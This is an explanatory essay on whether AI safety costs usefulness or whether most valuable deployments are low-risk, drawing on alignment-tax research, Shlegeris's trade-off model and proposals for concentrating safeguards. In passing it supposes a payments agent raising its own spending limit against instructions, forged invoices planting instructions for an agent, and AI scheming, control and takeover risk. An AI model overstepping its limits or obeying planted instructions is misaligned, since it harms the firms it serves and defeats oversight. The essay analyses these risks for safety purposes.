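# Do safety and usefulness trade off in AI deployment, or are most useful deployments low-risk?

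## What safety, usefulness and risk tiers mean

An AI deployment is an AI model put to use with particular users, tools, permissions and oversight. A bank's customer chatbot is one deployment, and a programming assistant that runs on the same model is another. Developers, their customers and governments have to decide which deployments to allow and with what precautions, and they disagree about how much usefulness the precautions sacrifice. One view is that getting more safety means giving up some usefulness, and vice versa. A second is that deployments differ so widely in risk that much of the value comes from those where very little can go wrong. A third is that the abilities that make AI valuable also make it dangerous, so safe deployments tend to be less valuable.

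Usefulness here means the value a deployment gives to its users or its developer, such as hours saved or revenue earned. Safety means low expected harm, counting both how likely and how severe the harms are. A deployment can do well or badly on both. For example, a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice is neither safe nor useful.

### One model in three settings

The models behind today's chatbots are general-purpose. One model can translate, summarise, write software and answer questions about tax, so what surrounds it can change while the model stays the same.

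Suppose a student pastes an essay into a text box and asks the model to correct the spelling. About the worst the model can do is introduce a mistake or change the meaning of a sentence, and the student reads the result before handing it in.

Now suppose a firm connects the same model to its accounting software and bank account and lets it pay invoices. The model is now an agent, an AI system with tools that let it act. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and here a tool call can move money. If the model misreads a digit, the firm can lose money, and anyone who can send the firm an invoice can try to plant instructions for the model in it.

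Finally, suppose a company deploys a model it developed internally, to write code on its own systems. Only employees use the model, so outsiders have little chance to misuse it. But the model may have permissions that no customer would grant, and a flaw in its code can spread to whatever the company builds on that code, including the software staff use to check the next model.

The model itself is the same in all three cases. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. They call this "downstream" safety. Safety work on the most advanced AI models has mostly been "upstream", meaning that it examines what the model can do regardless of the application, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb.

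Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for the downstream view in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). One of their examples is phishing, which uses deceptive emails to get people to open a harmful link or file. A phishing email reads like an ordinary email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The damage comes from the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some precautions make sense inside the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that models should refuse some requests outright, such as those for sexual images of children, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Most of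 the risk depends on how a model is deployed, but its abilities limit what can go wrong in any setting. For example, a model that cannot write working attack software still cannot write it when someone connects the model to a bank.

### Expected harm

In safety-critical industries, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain, risk means severity times likelihood. A deployment can go wrong in many ways, so its expected harm is a sum over all of them:

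expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

Each p is the probability of one possible harm over a period of use, and each s is the severity of that harm. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on the vocabulary of safety engineering, traces this idea to a 1711 Royal Society paper by De Moivre.

Under the formula, a rare catastrophe can account for most of the expected harm even if it never appears in a firm's records. Suppose the payments agent gets one payment in a hundred slightly wrong, and each error costs €20 to correct (all figures here are invented). The expected harm from these errors is 20 cents per payment. Suppose also that once in a million payments, a forged invoice leads the agent to empty the account, at a loss of €5 million. That adds €5 of expected harm per payment, 25 times as much as the small errors. A firm that makes 10,000 payments a month has an almost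 90% chance of avoiding the catastrophe in its first year, in which case the harm estimated from its records would be only 20 cents per payment.

Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* gives a numerical version. Someone draws numbers that are nearly all small, except that about one in a thousand is around a million. After a million draws, the average seems settled near 1,000. Then a single draw of 10 billion raises it to about 10,000. Statisticians call such a distribution long-tailed, and AI Safety, Ethics and Society's *Tail Events and Black Swans* warns that in long-tailed domains the rare extremes can dominate the total. A clean record is therefore poor evidence about rare, extreme harms, even though it is good evidence about frequent ones.

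The quantities in this sum are hard to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophic outcomes from AI are rare, depend on context and have little data behind them. Severity also has no common unit, since harms can involve money, privacy or lives, and Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit methods work poorly for harms that nobody can quantify. People can still often say with some confidence that one deployment is riskier than another without having a figure for either.

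### Where the harm comes from

An international expert report, which Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* summarises, sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Malfunctions" there covers everything from ordinary product faults to loss of control over autonomous systems. For judging deployments it helps to split that category, because the precautions differ. That leaves four sources:

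- **Misuse.** A person uses the system to do harm. A clerk has the payments agent pay a company that the clerk secretly owns.
- **Accident.** The system fails at a legitimate task. The agent pays the same supplier twice.
- **Action against instructions.** The system is competent, but does something that its operator has forbidden. The agent meets a spending limit, finds that it has the permissions to raise the limit, and raises it.
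- **Accumulation.** Each use does little or no harm, and the total is serious. If thousands of firms rely on one model and it has one blind spot for forged invoices, they may all lose money in the same week.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, mention that last worry, that many applications which depend on one model may fail together, as a conjecture. Some harms also accumulate as more people are exposed, and Williams and colleagues give bad health advice and damage to users' mental health as examples.

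A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk of a deployment. It usually addresses some of these sources of risk but not others. Checking users' identities deters misuse but doesn't prevent double payments. A spending limit caps the losses from accidents, but only if the agent cannot change it.

### What in the setting changes the risk

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) breaks risk down into hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. Much of the hazard comes from the model, but exposure (how much of the world the hazard can reach) and vulnerability (how badly a given error hurts) depend mostly on the deployment. Five features of the deployment matter most, and the three uses of the same model differ on all of them.

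| Feature | Correcting spelling | Paying invoices | Writing the developer's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Anyone with an account | Finance staff and, indirectly, anyone who can send an invoice | Employees |
| Tools | None | Accounting software, bank account | Code stores, servers |
| Autonomy | One answer at a time | Many payments between human decisions | Long tasks with many steps |
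| Undoing mistakes | The writer ignores the correction | Hard once the money has left | Easy for one change, hard once other systems depend on it |
| Who checks | The writer, at once | An accountant, perhaps at the end of the month | Colleagues and automated tests |

The features that make a model riskier often make it more useful too. Kapoor and colleagues describe this for open models, whose developers publish the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) for anyone to download. The developer cannot take the weights back, see what people do with them, or stop users from training the safeguards away. But a hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and a company can adapt it freely to its own data. Autonomy involves a similar trade-off, since an agent that asks permission before every payment is safer but saves less time.

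### Levels and tiers

Crawford (2023), in The Roots of Progress' *Levels of safety for AI and other technologies*, proposed a rough scale that applies to any technology:

1. So dangerous that nobody can use it safely, like the most destructive weapons.
2. Safe only with great care, like flying an airliner. Societies mostly restrict such things to trained professionals.
3. Safe unless someone is reckless or malicious, like driving a car.
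4. So safe that nobody can do serious harm with it, like most household goods.

Crawford attributes much of the disagreement over whether AI "is safe" to people having different levels in mind. At level 2 or 3, experts can use a technology safely, but a malicious person could also do great damage with it.

Crawford adds that safety is a property of a technology "as embedded in a social system", including its law and culture. For example, he puts taking a prescription drug at level 3 and prescribing it at level 2. The drug is the same in both cases, but taking it is fairly safe because the patient needs a doctor's prescription to get it. By the same reasoning, one AI model can be at several levels, near level 4 when it corrects spelling and at level 2 when it controls a bank account. Crawford also observes that how tightly a society regulates a technology reflects its value as well as its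 danger, so regulation is an imperfect guide to how much harm the technology does.

A risk tier turns a scale of this kind into policy by grouping uses, settings or models with similar expected harm under the same rules. The European Union's AI Act sets legal tiers, while the leading AI developers mostly sort their models by capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stricter safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls these thresholds the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks. The thresholds are a stand-in for risk, and Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability shows that harm is possible but leaves out the circumstances that make it likely or unlikely. They also criticize classification schemes because a general-purpose model does not fit into one category and companies have reason to game the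 definitions.

### Two meanings of "negligible risk"

Someone who calls the risk of a deployment negligible may mean that it falls below an absolute floor, a level of harm so low that society accepts it whatever the alternatives. Other industries have set such levels numerically. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues report, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a simplified AI example in which an organisation sets its threshold at 0.25, estimates a system's risk score at 0.18, and deploys it. The difficulty lies in estimating the risk score reliably.

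The other meaning is that the AI adds little to a risk that exists anyway. This is marginal risk, the harm that a deployment adds beyond what would happen without it. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it in cases of misuse:

1. name the threat and who is behind it;
2. establish how large the risk already is;
3. list the defences that already exist;
4. look for evidence that the model adds to the risk;
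5. ask how easily new defences could absorb the addition;
6. state the assumptions.

They applied the scheme to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own two trial cases, they judged that the open models of early 2024 added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws and a great deal to the risk from fake sexual images of real people. They expected these judgements to change as abilities and defences did.

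A deployment can have low marginal risk but high total risk, or the reverse. A payments agent that makes fewer errors than the clerk it replaces has negative marginal risk, but it may still lose more money than the firm can afford. A reply to the web essay *Marginal risk is BS* gives a more extreme example. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and there is only a 10% chance that such systems will have been made safe by then. The total probability of catastrophe is about 89%, compared with about 86% if there were only two developers, so the third could say it added less than three percentage points.

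Marginal risk also depends on the choice of baseline, so a claim that it is negligible means little unless the baseline is named. Williams and colleagues list four: a human doing the task, the world at some earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a fixed baseline gives consistency but could handicap development. A moving baseline lets risk increase gradually. In an example from *Marginal risk is BS*, ten companies each add 1% in a month, and the total grows by 10% although every step looked small. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify whether they compare a new model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

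### Two questions that the debate runs together

"Do safety and usefulness trade off?" can mean whether a single deployment becomes less useful when its operator makes it safer. Researchers call any such loss of usefulness the alignment tax. The question can also mean whether, across many deployments, the more useful ones are also the riskier ones. People confuse these two questions, but answering the first does not answer the second.

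Another invented example shows why. A firm uses a model to summarise reports for all its staff, which is worth €1,000,000 a year and carries €10,000 of expected harm. It also runs the payments agent, which is worth €200,000 a year and carries €100,000 of expected harm. The firm then adds a filter to the summaries, which halves the expected harm to €5,000 but sometimes blocks a harmless report, reducing the value to €980,000. It also requires human approval of payments, which cuts the expected harm to €20,000, but the approver's time reduces the value to €150,000.

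Safeguards reduced the value of both deployments, but the more useful deployment, the summaries, was also the less risky one, both before and after the safeguards. The trade-off was worthwhile for approval, which gave up €50,000 of value to avoid €80,000 of harm, but not for the filter, which gave up €20,000 to avoid €5,000. The opposite pattern is also possible, where safeguards cost almost nothing everywhere, for example because a log lets staff reverse any mistake, but the most valuable deployments remain the most dangerous.

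The two questions do affect each other when a safeguard applies to risky and harmless deployments alike. If a developer builds a refusal into a model, every deployment of that model becomes less useful, including those that were never risky. How much less depends on what the refusal blocks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two cases. A model that refuses to produce any nude image will turn down some harmless requests, and many developers accept that loss. A model that refused to write any email, in order to prevent phishing, would lose one of its most ordinary uses, and this would mostly affect people who posed no danger.

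## The view that safety costs usefulness

People who hold this view usually describe the tradeoff as an alignment tax. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend, and the tax can include extra money and time as well as lost usefulness. Much of the debate is about how large the tax is, who will bear it, and whether research can eliminate it.

### From development time to three taxes

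An early version of the argument was that safety work slows development. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, imagined two projects with the same ideas and computers, both trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. One project cuts every possible corner. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, because it builds extra components, tests for longer, needs more approvals for each change, and has to reject quick solutions that it can't inspect. He compared the work to building a space probe, which nobody can fix after launch, and to writing NASA software that cost 100 times as much per line as usual.

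The 50% figure is a judgement based on analogies, and nobody has measured it. It applies to a system so powerful that it has to work the first time, so it's a poor guide to what is lost by adding a filter to a chatbot.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped spread the term, discussed how to deal with the tax in his 2020 talk *Current work in AI alignment*. He described two options, according to a summary by markovial and Dakara, two contributors to an online forum for alignment research. Companies and governments can be willing to accept the tax, bearing the extra cost and holding a system back until it is aligned. Or researchers can reduce the tax, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by finding cheaper ways to align the existing kinds. markovial and Dakara also describe two extremes. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned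 system. If alignment destroyed all of a system's performance, people would have to choose between unsafe AI and no benefit from AI at all. Both writers expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes.

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic then tried to measure the tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wrote 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate, put these in front of each test question, and compared a model's scores with and without them. On two tests of writing Python code, the conversations made small models worse and the two largest models (13 billion and 52 billion weights) better. On a language test called Lambada, models of every size did slightly worse with the conversations, though changes in formatting affected scores far more. The team warned that stronger interventions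 might still reduce performance. Adding text to a prompt is about the mildest intervention possible, so the experiment showed that the tax can be negative but gave little evidence of how often it is.

Around the end of 2022 Jan Leike, who was leading alignment work at OpenAI, split the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- **Performance tax.** The aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one.
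- **Development tax.** Alignment takes researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who rate the model's answers.
- **Time-to-deployment tax.** Alignment delays the release.

His main example was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guessed that it cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The work took about nine months the first time, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could do it within three months by reusing data and code.

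Leike also proposed a way to put a price on lost performance. Suppose the aligned model does worse at a task, but catches up if it spends more computing power on each answer. The extra computing power, as a percentage, is the tax. If the model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times as much computing power, so the tax is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts all four answers as extra, although the model would have written one of them anyway.)

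Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways. A developer could afford a much larger tax on work inside its own laboratory. If a company used AI to do alignment research, and the computing cost 1% as much as developing its next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%. The company might well pay this for work that isn't competing for customers.

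Later researchers often use the term more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. By that definition, a method has no tax if the scores stay the same, even if it took a team a year to develop. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both the loss of capability and the difficulty of implementing a method, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt methods that are easy to implement and cause little loss of capability.

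### Shlegeris's model of the trade-off

How a developer responds when safety measures reduce usefulness depends on its other goals. Buck Shlegeris modelled this choice in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, published in June 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. In the model, a developer is willing or able to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, called its safety budget. It uses this budget on the measures that reduce risk the most for the usefulness lost.

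Suppose the firm with the payments agent from the previous section can choose among these options (the figures are again invented):

| Option | Value per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| Spending cap | €190,000 | €60,000 |
| Weekly review of the payment log | €170,000 | €70,000 |
| Human approval of new payees | €175,000 | €40,000 |
| Human approval of every payment | €150,000 | €20,000 |

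The weekly review is a bad choice, because the spending cap is cheaper and safer. The other four options form the Pareto frontier, the set of options where the firm can't get more safety without losing value. If its safety budget is €30,000, its best option is to have someone approve new payees, which leaves €40,000 of expected harm.

Someone who wants the firm to be safer can try to improve the technique or persuade the firm to spend more. If a new tool halved the time it takes to approve a payment, approving every payment would cost €25,000 instead of €50,000, and the firm could cut expected harm to €20,000 without a bigger budget. Shlegeris calls this pushing out the frontier. Without the tool, the firm could reach the same level of harm by raising its budget to €50,000. An AI developer with a large enough safety budget could decide not to train or deploy a model at all if it couldn't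 control the risks.

One reason Shlegeris gives for why a developer might do only a limited amount for safety is pressure to move quickly. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the values and beliefs of people who worry about safety, but has to move fast. For example, it may have a competitor one year behind and think it would be disastrous to let that competitor catch up. Making such a developer more capable can lead it to do more for safety, because once it is moving fast, it values extra safety more than extra speed. Shlegeris expects this effect to be weaker in practice, since advances leak to competitors through products, hiring, conversation and hacking. Better evidence also helps this developer. If it learns that its AI is likely to be scheming (pretending to be aligned while pursuing other goals), it can accept more delay, and if scheming turns out to be unlikely, it can focus on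 other risks.

The other reason is "limited political will", where the developer cares much less about the risk than some people who have some influence over the developer. "Usefulness" then means whatever the developer is trying to achieve, and "safety" means how good the outcome is according to the people pushing for safety. In the simplest case, some valuable employees threaten to quit, and the company agrees to concessions that reduce usefulness by up to a certain amount. If the employees choose the concessions, they will pick the ones that reduce risk the most within that limit, so the company doesn't need to share their concerns for the concessions to be effective. If the company has the same values as the employees but expects less danger, evidence of the danger may be enough to change its mind.

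### Is a larger safety budget always better?

Shlegeris's model is compatible with several definitions of safety and usefulness. Safety can be the probability that the developer's own AI doesn't cause a catastrophe by acting against the developer's intentions, and usefulness the probability that nobody else causes a catastrophe. Usefulness then includes the developer's ability to protect the world from a more reckless competitor's AI. Usefulness can also be measured as how fast the developer progresses towards its goals, compared with how fast it would go if it ignored the danger from its own AI. By this measure, a safeguard might reduce usefulness as much as slowing down all of the developer's staff and computers by 20%. Redwood's research has also defined safety as how well things go if the AI is scheming, and usefulness as how well they go if it isn't.

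Shlegeris thinks it doesn't much matter which definition one picks, because a reasonable developer will weigh the two quantities sensibly either way. One reader of the post disagreed about what follows, arguing that if both quantities are about avoiding catastrophes, we should care about them equally, and a reasonable developer would already be trading them one for one. If a delay reduces the risk from the developer's own AI by two percentage points but increases the risk from everyone else's by three, total risk rises by about one point. Persuading this developer to spend more on safety would therefore make the world more dangerous, and only better techniques would help.

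The reader still thought it made sense to want larger safety budgets in practice, because the leading developers are not perfectly reasonable and create more risk with their own AI than they avert elsewhere. That could change if a company became so reluctant to hand work over to AI that pushing for more usefulness would reduce total risk.

This objection covers fewer deployments than it may seem to. A firm that approves its payments more slowly loses only money, because the delay doesn't make anyone else's AI more dangerous. The one-for-one trade applies to developers who believe that their own progress protects the world from someone else's AI, and a company that would profit from going faster has an obvious motive to believe that.

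### When outsiders decide what counts as safe

Shlegeris says the model works when the people pushing for safety also choose the measures, or when the developer agrees with them about what is dangerous. He says it works badly when a developer responds to pressure from people who judge safety differently, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer will then look for the easiest way to satisfy those people, which may do little to reduce the risk.

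In the payments agent example, suppose the firm's insurer insists on the weekly log review because it produces a signed document that the insurer can file. The firm gives up €30,000 of value and averts €30,000 of harm. A spending cap would have averted €40,000 of harm at a third of the cost, but the insurer didn't ask for one. Doubling the firm's safety budget wouldn't help much if the insurer spent the extra money on more reviews.

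Shlegeris gives three examples involving AI companies. A company that responds to criticism from employees who haven't thought carefully about the issue will do whatever placates them most easily. External risk assessors have to concentrate on problems they can explain to their audience, so the company will concentrate on those too. And lawmakers who require specific safeguards have to choose them in advance, prefer ones an inspector can verify, and deal with lobbying over the wording.

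A law that limited the total risk, for example by capping the chance of an AI takeover per year, would avoid this problem, since companies would have to find the cheapest way to get below the limit. Shlegeris doubts that governments will pass one. He personally expects companies to impose risks of something like 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed this would do something much more drastic than set a limit. So if companies did report that they were below a legal limit, he would expect their risk assessments to be inaccurate. Readers who think the risk is far lower have less reason to share his pessimism about such laws.

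Shlegeris advises judging proposals partly by political feasibility, meaning how much effort it takes to get a company to adopt them. This depends on how much usefulness the company would lose, but also on whether the request is easy to understand, who happens to support it, and whether outsiders can check that the company has complied. He also favours techniques that still work when a company implements them half-heartedly. He suspects that these situations matter more than the ones his model describes well. If he's right, how much a safeguard reduces usefulness is often a poor predictor of whether a developer will adopt it.

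### A tax that changes as AI improves

This section has so far treated the safety tax as fixed, but it may be much higher for some generations of AI than for others. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) starts from two ways of talking about safety that are hard to reconcile. Some people talk about solving the alignment problem, after which the work is done, and others talk about a safety tax, which sounds permanent.

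Both views can be right for different technologies. Builders deal with fire by using fire-resistant materials, and the same solution works for much larger buildings. Cotton-Barratt calls this a once-and-done problem. Computer security is an ongoing problem, because each advance in computing gives attackers new ways in. Many problems are a mixture, requiring one large effort and then a little work indefinitely.

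To compare them, let C be the total amount invested in making a technology more capable, and S(C) the total investment in safety that it needs at that point. Then:

safety tax = S(C) / C

Suppose a safety problem can be solved once for €50 million. The safety tax is 50% when investment in capability is €100 million, and falls to 0.5% when investment reaches €10 billion. If the problem is ongoing and needs another €1 of safety spending for every €10 spent on capability, the tax stays at 10%. If the problem gets harder faster than investment grows, the tax keeps rising.

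Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak in the middle of development for most dangerous technologies. Weak technologies need little safety work. Once a technology is fully mature, people only have to apply what they already know, and the tax settles at a long-run level. In between, they also have to research how to make the technology safe. He thinks the height of this peak matters most for whether the world manages to coordinate, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts, and the long-run level. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to keep up with, but keeping up would take very serious coordination if safety ever needed 1,000 times as much investment as capability.

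Safety also comes in degrees, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with a set of contours, one for each level of risk people might tolerate. When engineers understand a problem well, the contours lie close together, and a little more spending on safety reduces the risk a lot. For AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is, so a 10% tax might be more than enough or far too little.

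Cotton-Barratt suspects that the safety tax will peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, somewhat better than people at most intellectual work. If so, a small tax on today's models is weak evidence about the tax at the peak. Leike expected the tax to increase because InstructGPT's training relied on people judging the model's answers, which they will struggle to do once the tasks are too hard for them to evaluate. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that this model of the tax is simplified. Neither capability nor safety is really a single number, and some safety work may be impossible to start until AI reaches a certain level, however much money is available.

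### Dials that trade safety for capability

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that some trade-offs will remain whatever researchers discover. He pictured a dial on an AGI with "more safe but less capable" at one end and "less safe but more capable" at the other, and gave four examples:

- **Testing.** Time, staff and computers that a company spends on testing one model aren't available for training the next.
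- **Human oversight.** An AI that can carry out plans without waiting for people to understand them gets more done.
- **Resources.** Money, extra computers and unrestricted internet access all make an AI more capable, and make any failure harder to contain.
- **Norms and laws.** An AI that stays well clear of anything questionable will also miss some actions that would have been very good.

Byrnes noted that some testing makes an AI more capable, because it helps the developers understand what is going wrong. A developer that cared only about capability would therefore do some testing, and the trade-off begins with any testing beyond that amount. The same is true of many safeguards. The first few checks on a payments agent may make it more useful by catching errors, while the hundredth mostly slows it down.

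Byrnes thought it was a mistake to reject a safety proposal for having a dial like these, since every approach has them. He would reject a proposal only if the safe AI it produced could never match an unsafe one, even with unlimited time and computing power, and was also too weak to help with research on making stronger AI safe. He would judge any other proposal by the size of its tax, preferring a smaller one.

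One commenter thought this was too simple, arguing that governments need dials whose settings they can check from outside, and that the cost to companies is secondary. Byrnes agreed that outside checks help and added this to his post, but he maintained that the cost still matters, since people put far more effort into evading an 80% tax than a 0.1% tax, even though governments enforce both.

### Can the tax be negative?

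Other researchers argue that safety can make AI more useful. In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, Berg and colleagues (2024) give reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as their main example. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers developed the method, and it made models less toxic and much more useful. All the leading developers adopted it, including some that Berg and colleagues say hardly seem to care about alignment. According to Leike, people on average preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

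Their other examples are weaker. They credit the improved safety and reasoning of OpenAI's o1 models to training that rewards each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. They also hope developers can build something like empathy into AI, so that it takes other people's interests into account, but they present this as a direction for research.

There is a simple argument that the tax can't be negative. An unsafe AI can choose from all possible plans, while a safe one has to choose from the plans that are safe. The best safe plan can't be better than the best plan overall:

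value of the best safe plan ≤ value of the best plan

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the unsafe AI searches for the best plan for its user. A language model that has had only its initial training instead continues whatever text it receives, and may answer a question with more questions. Almost any training that gets it to help will make it more useful, so an aligned model can easily be more useful than this unaligned one.

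How negative the tax looks therefore depends on which models are compared. RLHF usually rewards both helpful and harmless answers. A commenter on the post by Berg and colleagues suggested that if developers told raters to ignore harm and reward only helpfulness, the model would probably become more capable still, since users often complain about refusals. Compared with that model, one also trained to be harmless would be less capable. Berg and colleagues replied that RLHF does far more than teach models to refuse. That is true, but it doesn't show that the part of RLHF that prevents harm leaves capability intact.

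The same commenter described an agent that thinks through the consequences of each action before taking it. A developer can use this technique to check whether an action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Checking both takes slightly longer than checking only whether the action will work, so the safety part has a small positive tax even though the technique as a whole makes the agent better. Competitors can copy the check for whether an action will work and leave out the ethical one. A negative tax would do what Berg and colleagues hope only if the safety and usefulness parts of a technique were inseparable. Their best case, which they don't claim to have found, is a technique that eliminates the risk of human extinction and improves capability so much that nobody could compete without it.

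Another commenter distinguished the effect of alignment research so far from whether a safe, extremely powerful AI is harder to build than a dangerous one. Alignment research could keep improving today's products while the dangerous AI remained easier to build. Berg and colleagues accepted the distinction. They also do not think that a negative tax would end all trade-offs. It would move the whole frontier outwards, but developers would still have to choose a point on it, so this view is compatible with Byrnes's dials.

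*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing language models, concludes from the evidence on alignment taxes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety inevitably reduces usefulness. That seems right for the methods developers use now. RLHF gave them a large gain that they would have wanted anyway, and the remaining dispute is about how much the next safeguard would reduce usefulness after they have made such gains.

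The cost of a safeguard also depends on how widely developers apply it. If a safeguard made 1% of tasks ten times as expensive and left the rest alone, the total cost would rise by only 9%. The usual worry is that a developer that pays a large "safety tax", the extra cost of making its AI safe, will lose customers to one that doesn't. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* points out that this assumes the developer pays the tax on everything its AI does.

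## The view that most useful deployments carry little risk

People who hold this view accept that some safeguards can make an AI much less useful. They think a developer needs those safeguards for only a small part of what its AI does, because most of the value comes from uses where little can go wrong. Whether they are right depends on how much of the value comes from deployments that could cause serious harm.

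### Ranking deployments by risk

To state the claim exactly, estimate the value v and the expected harm h of every deployment, and rank the deployments from the least harm per unit of value to the most. Then go down the ranking and add up both quantities. After the first k deployments:

share of value = (v₁ + … + vₖ) / total value

share of harm = (h₁ + … + hₖ) / total harm

The claim is that somewhere along the ranking the first share is large while the second is still tiny. Here is an example with three deployments (all figures are invented, in millions of euros a year):

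| Deployment | Value | Expected harm | Share of value so far | Share of harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting text | 50 | 0.001 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Answering customers' questions | 40 | 0.01 | 90% | 1.1% |
| Making payments | 10 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The first two deployments bring 90% of the value and about 1% of the harm. If the company stopped making payments with AI, it would lose 10% of the value and avoid almost all of the harm.

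For this view to hold, harm must be far more concentrated than value. If payments were worth 50 and text correction 10, harm would be just as concentrated, but avoiding it would mean giving up half the value. Suppose instead that a company runs 100 deployments, none worth more than 3% of the total, and two of them cause 99% of the harm. The other 98 then bring at least 94% of the value with only 1% of the harm. If harm were proportional to value, 90% of the value would always come with 90% of the harm, and the ranking would not help.

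The ranking doesn't show whether the company should give up payments, the last deployment. Payments bring in 10 and cause an expected harm of 1, so if the company bears that harm itself, it should keep them and look for precautions. The answer may differ if the harm falls on people who get none of the value.

Using such a ranking in practice has three problems. First, the small estimates of expected harm matter most and are the hardest to get right. If the expected harm from answering customers is 1 instead of 0.01, the first two deployments carry half of the total expected harm. If the harm were rare and extreme, a record without incidents wouldn't reveal the mistake.

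Second, the company may not be able to offer the safe deployments without also offering the dangerous one. A person who is given access to a general-purpose model to correct text may be able to ask it for attack software instead.

Third, a deployment can do harm through what it funds. An earlier forum post, *Current AI Models Seem Sufficient for Low-Risk, Beneficial AI*, argued that the models of its time were probably safe and could do a lot of good without much further scaling. The post tentatively favored encouraging their deployment but expressed reservations about accelerating risky AI development. Revenue from a harmless spelling corrector can help train a more dangerous model, and that harm is easy to leave out of the corrector's row in the table.

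Some early evidence supports this view. *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, by Chawla, Singh and colleagues, reports how six AI models rated 609 tasks from computer occupations. Risk varied more than reward, and 70 of the 74 high-risk tasks offered only medium rewards.

### Expensive safeguards for a few tasks

The same reasoning applies to the individual tasks within a deployment. Ozzie Gooen made this argument in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, which he posted on the online forum LessWrong on 15 June 2026. He thinks developers may be able to get much or most of the available safety benefit by reserving expensive, specialised agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. Let f be the share of tasks that get this treatment, and m the number of times as much as usual they cost. Then, compared with a system that has no special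 treatment:

total cost = 1 + f × (m − 1)

If 0.1% of tasks cost 100 times as much, the total is 1 + 0.001 × 99 = 1.099, an increase of about 10%.

A developer could spend the money on extra computation while the AI works, for instance by having other models check each step. Gooen points to Redwood Research's work on AI control, meaning ways to prevent damage even if the AI is trying to cause it. The developer could also use a more transparent, more robust or more heavily vetted model for critical tasks.

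He suggests two ways of separating the critical tasks from the rest:

1. **Learn which tasks are critical.** Some cases are fairly obvious. Developing and deploying the most advanced models is critical, and moving a large company's database is more critical than moving a local one. Gooen expects that if a developer simply offered more robust agents at 100 times the price, customers would choose them for some of the most important cases.
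2. **Redesign the work so that the critical part is small.** Companies don't give every employee access to the bank account. They give it to a few trusted people, and everyone else sends them requests. Similarly, one agent could read invoices and prepare payments, while only a second, heavily vetted agent has permission to send money.

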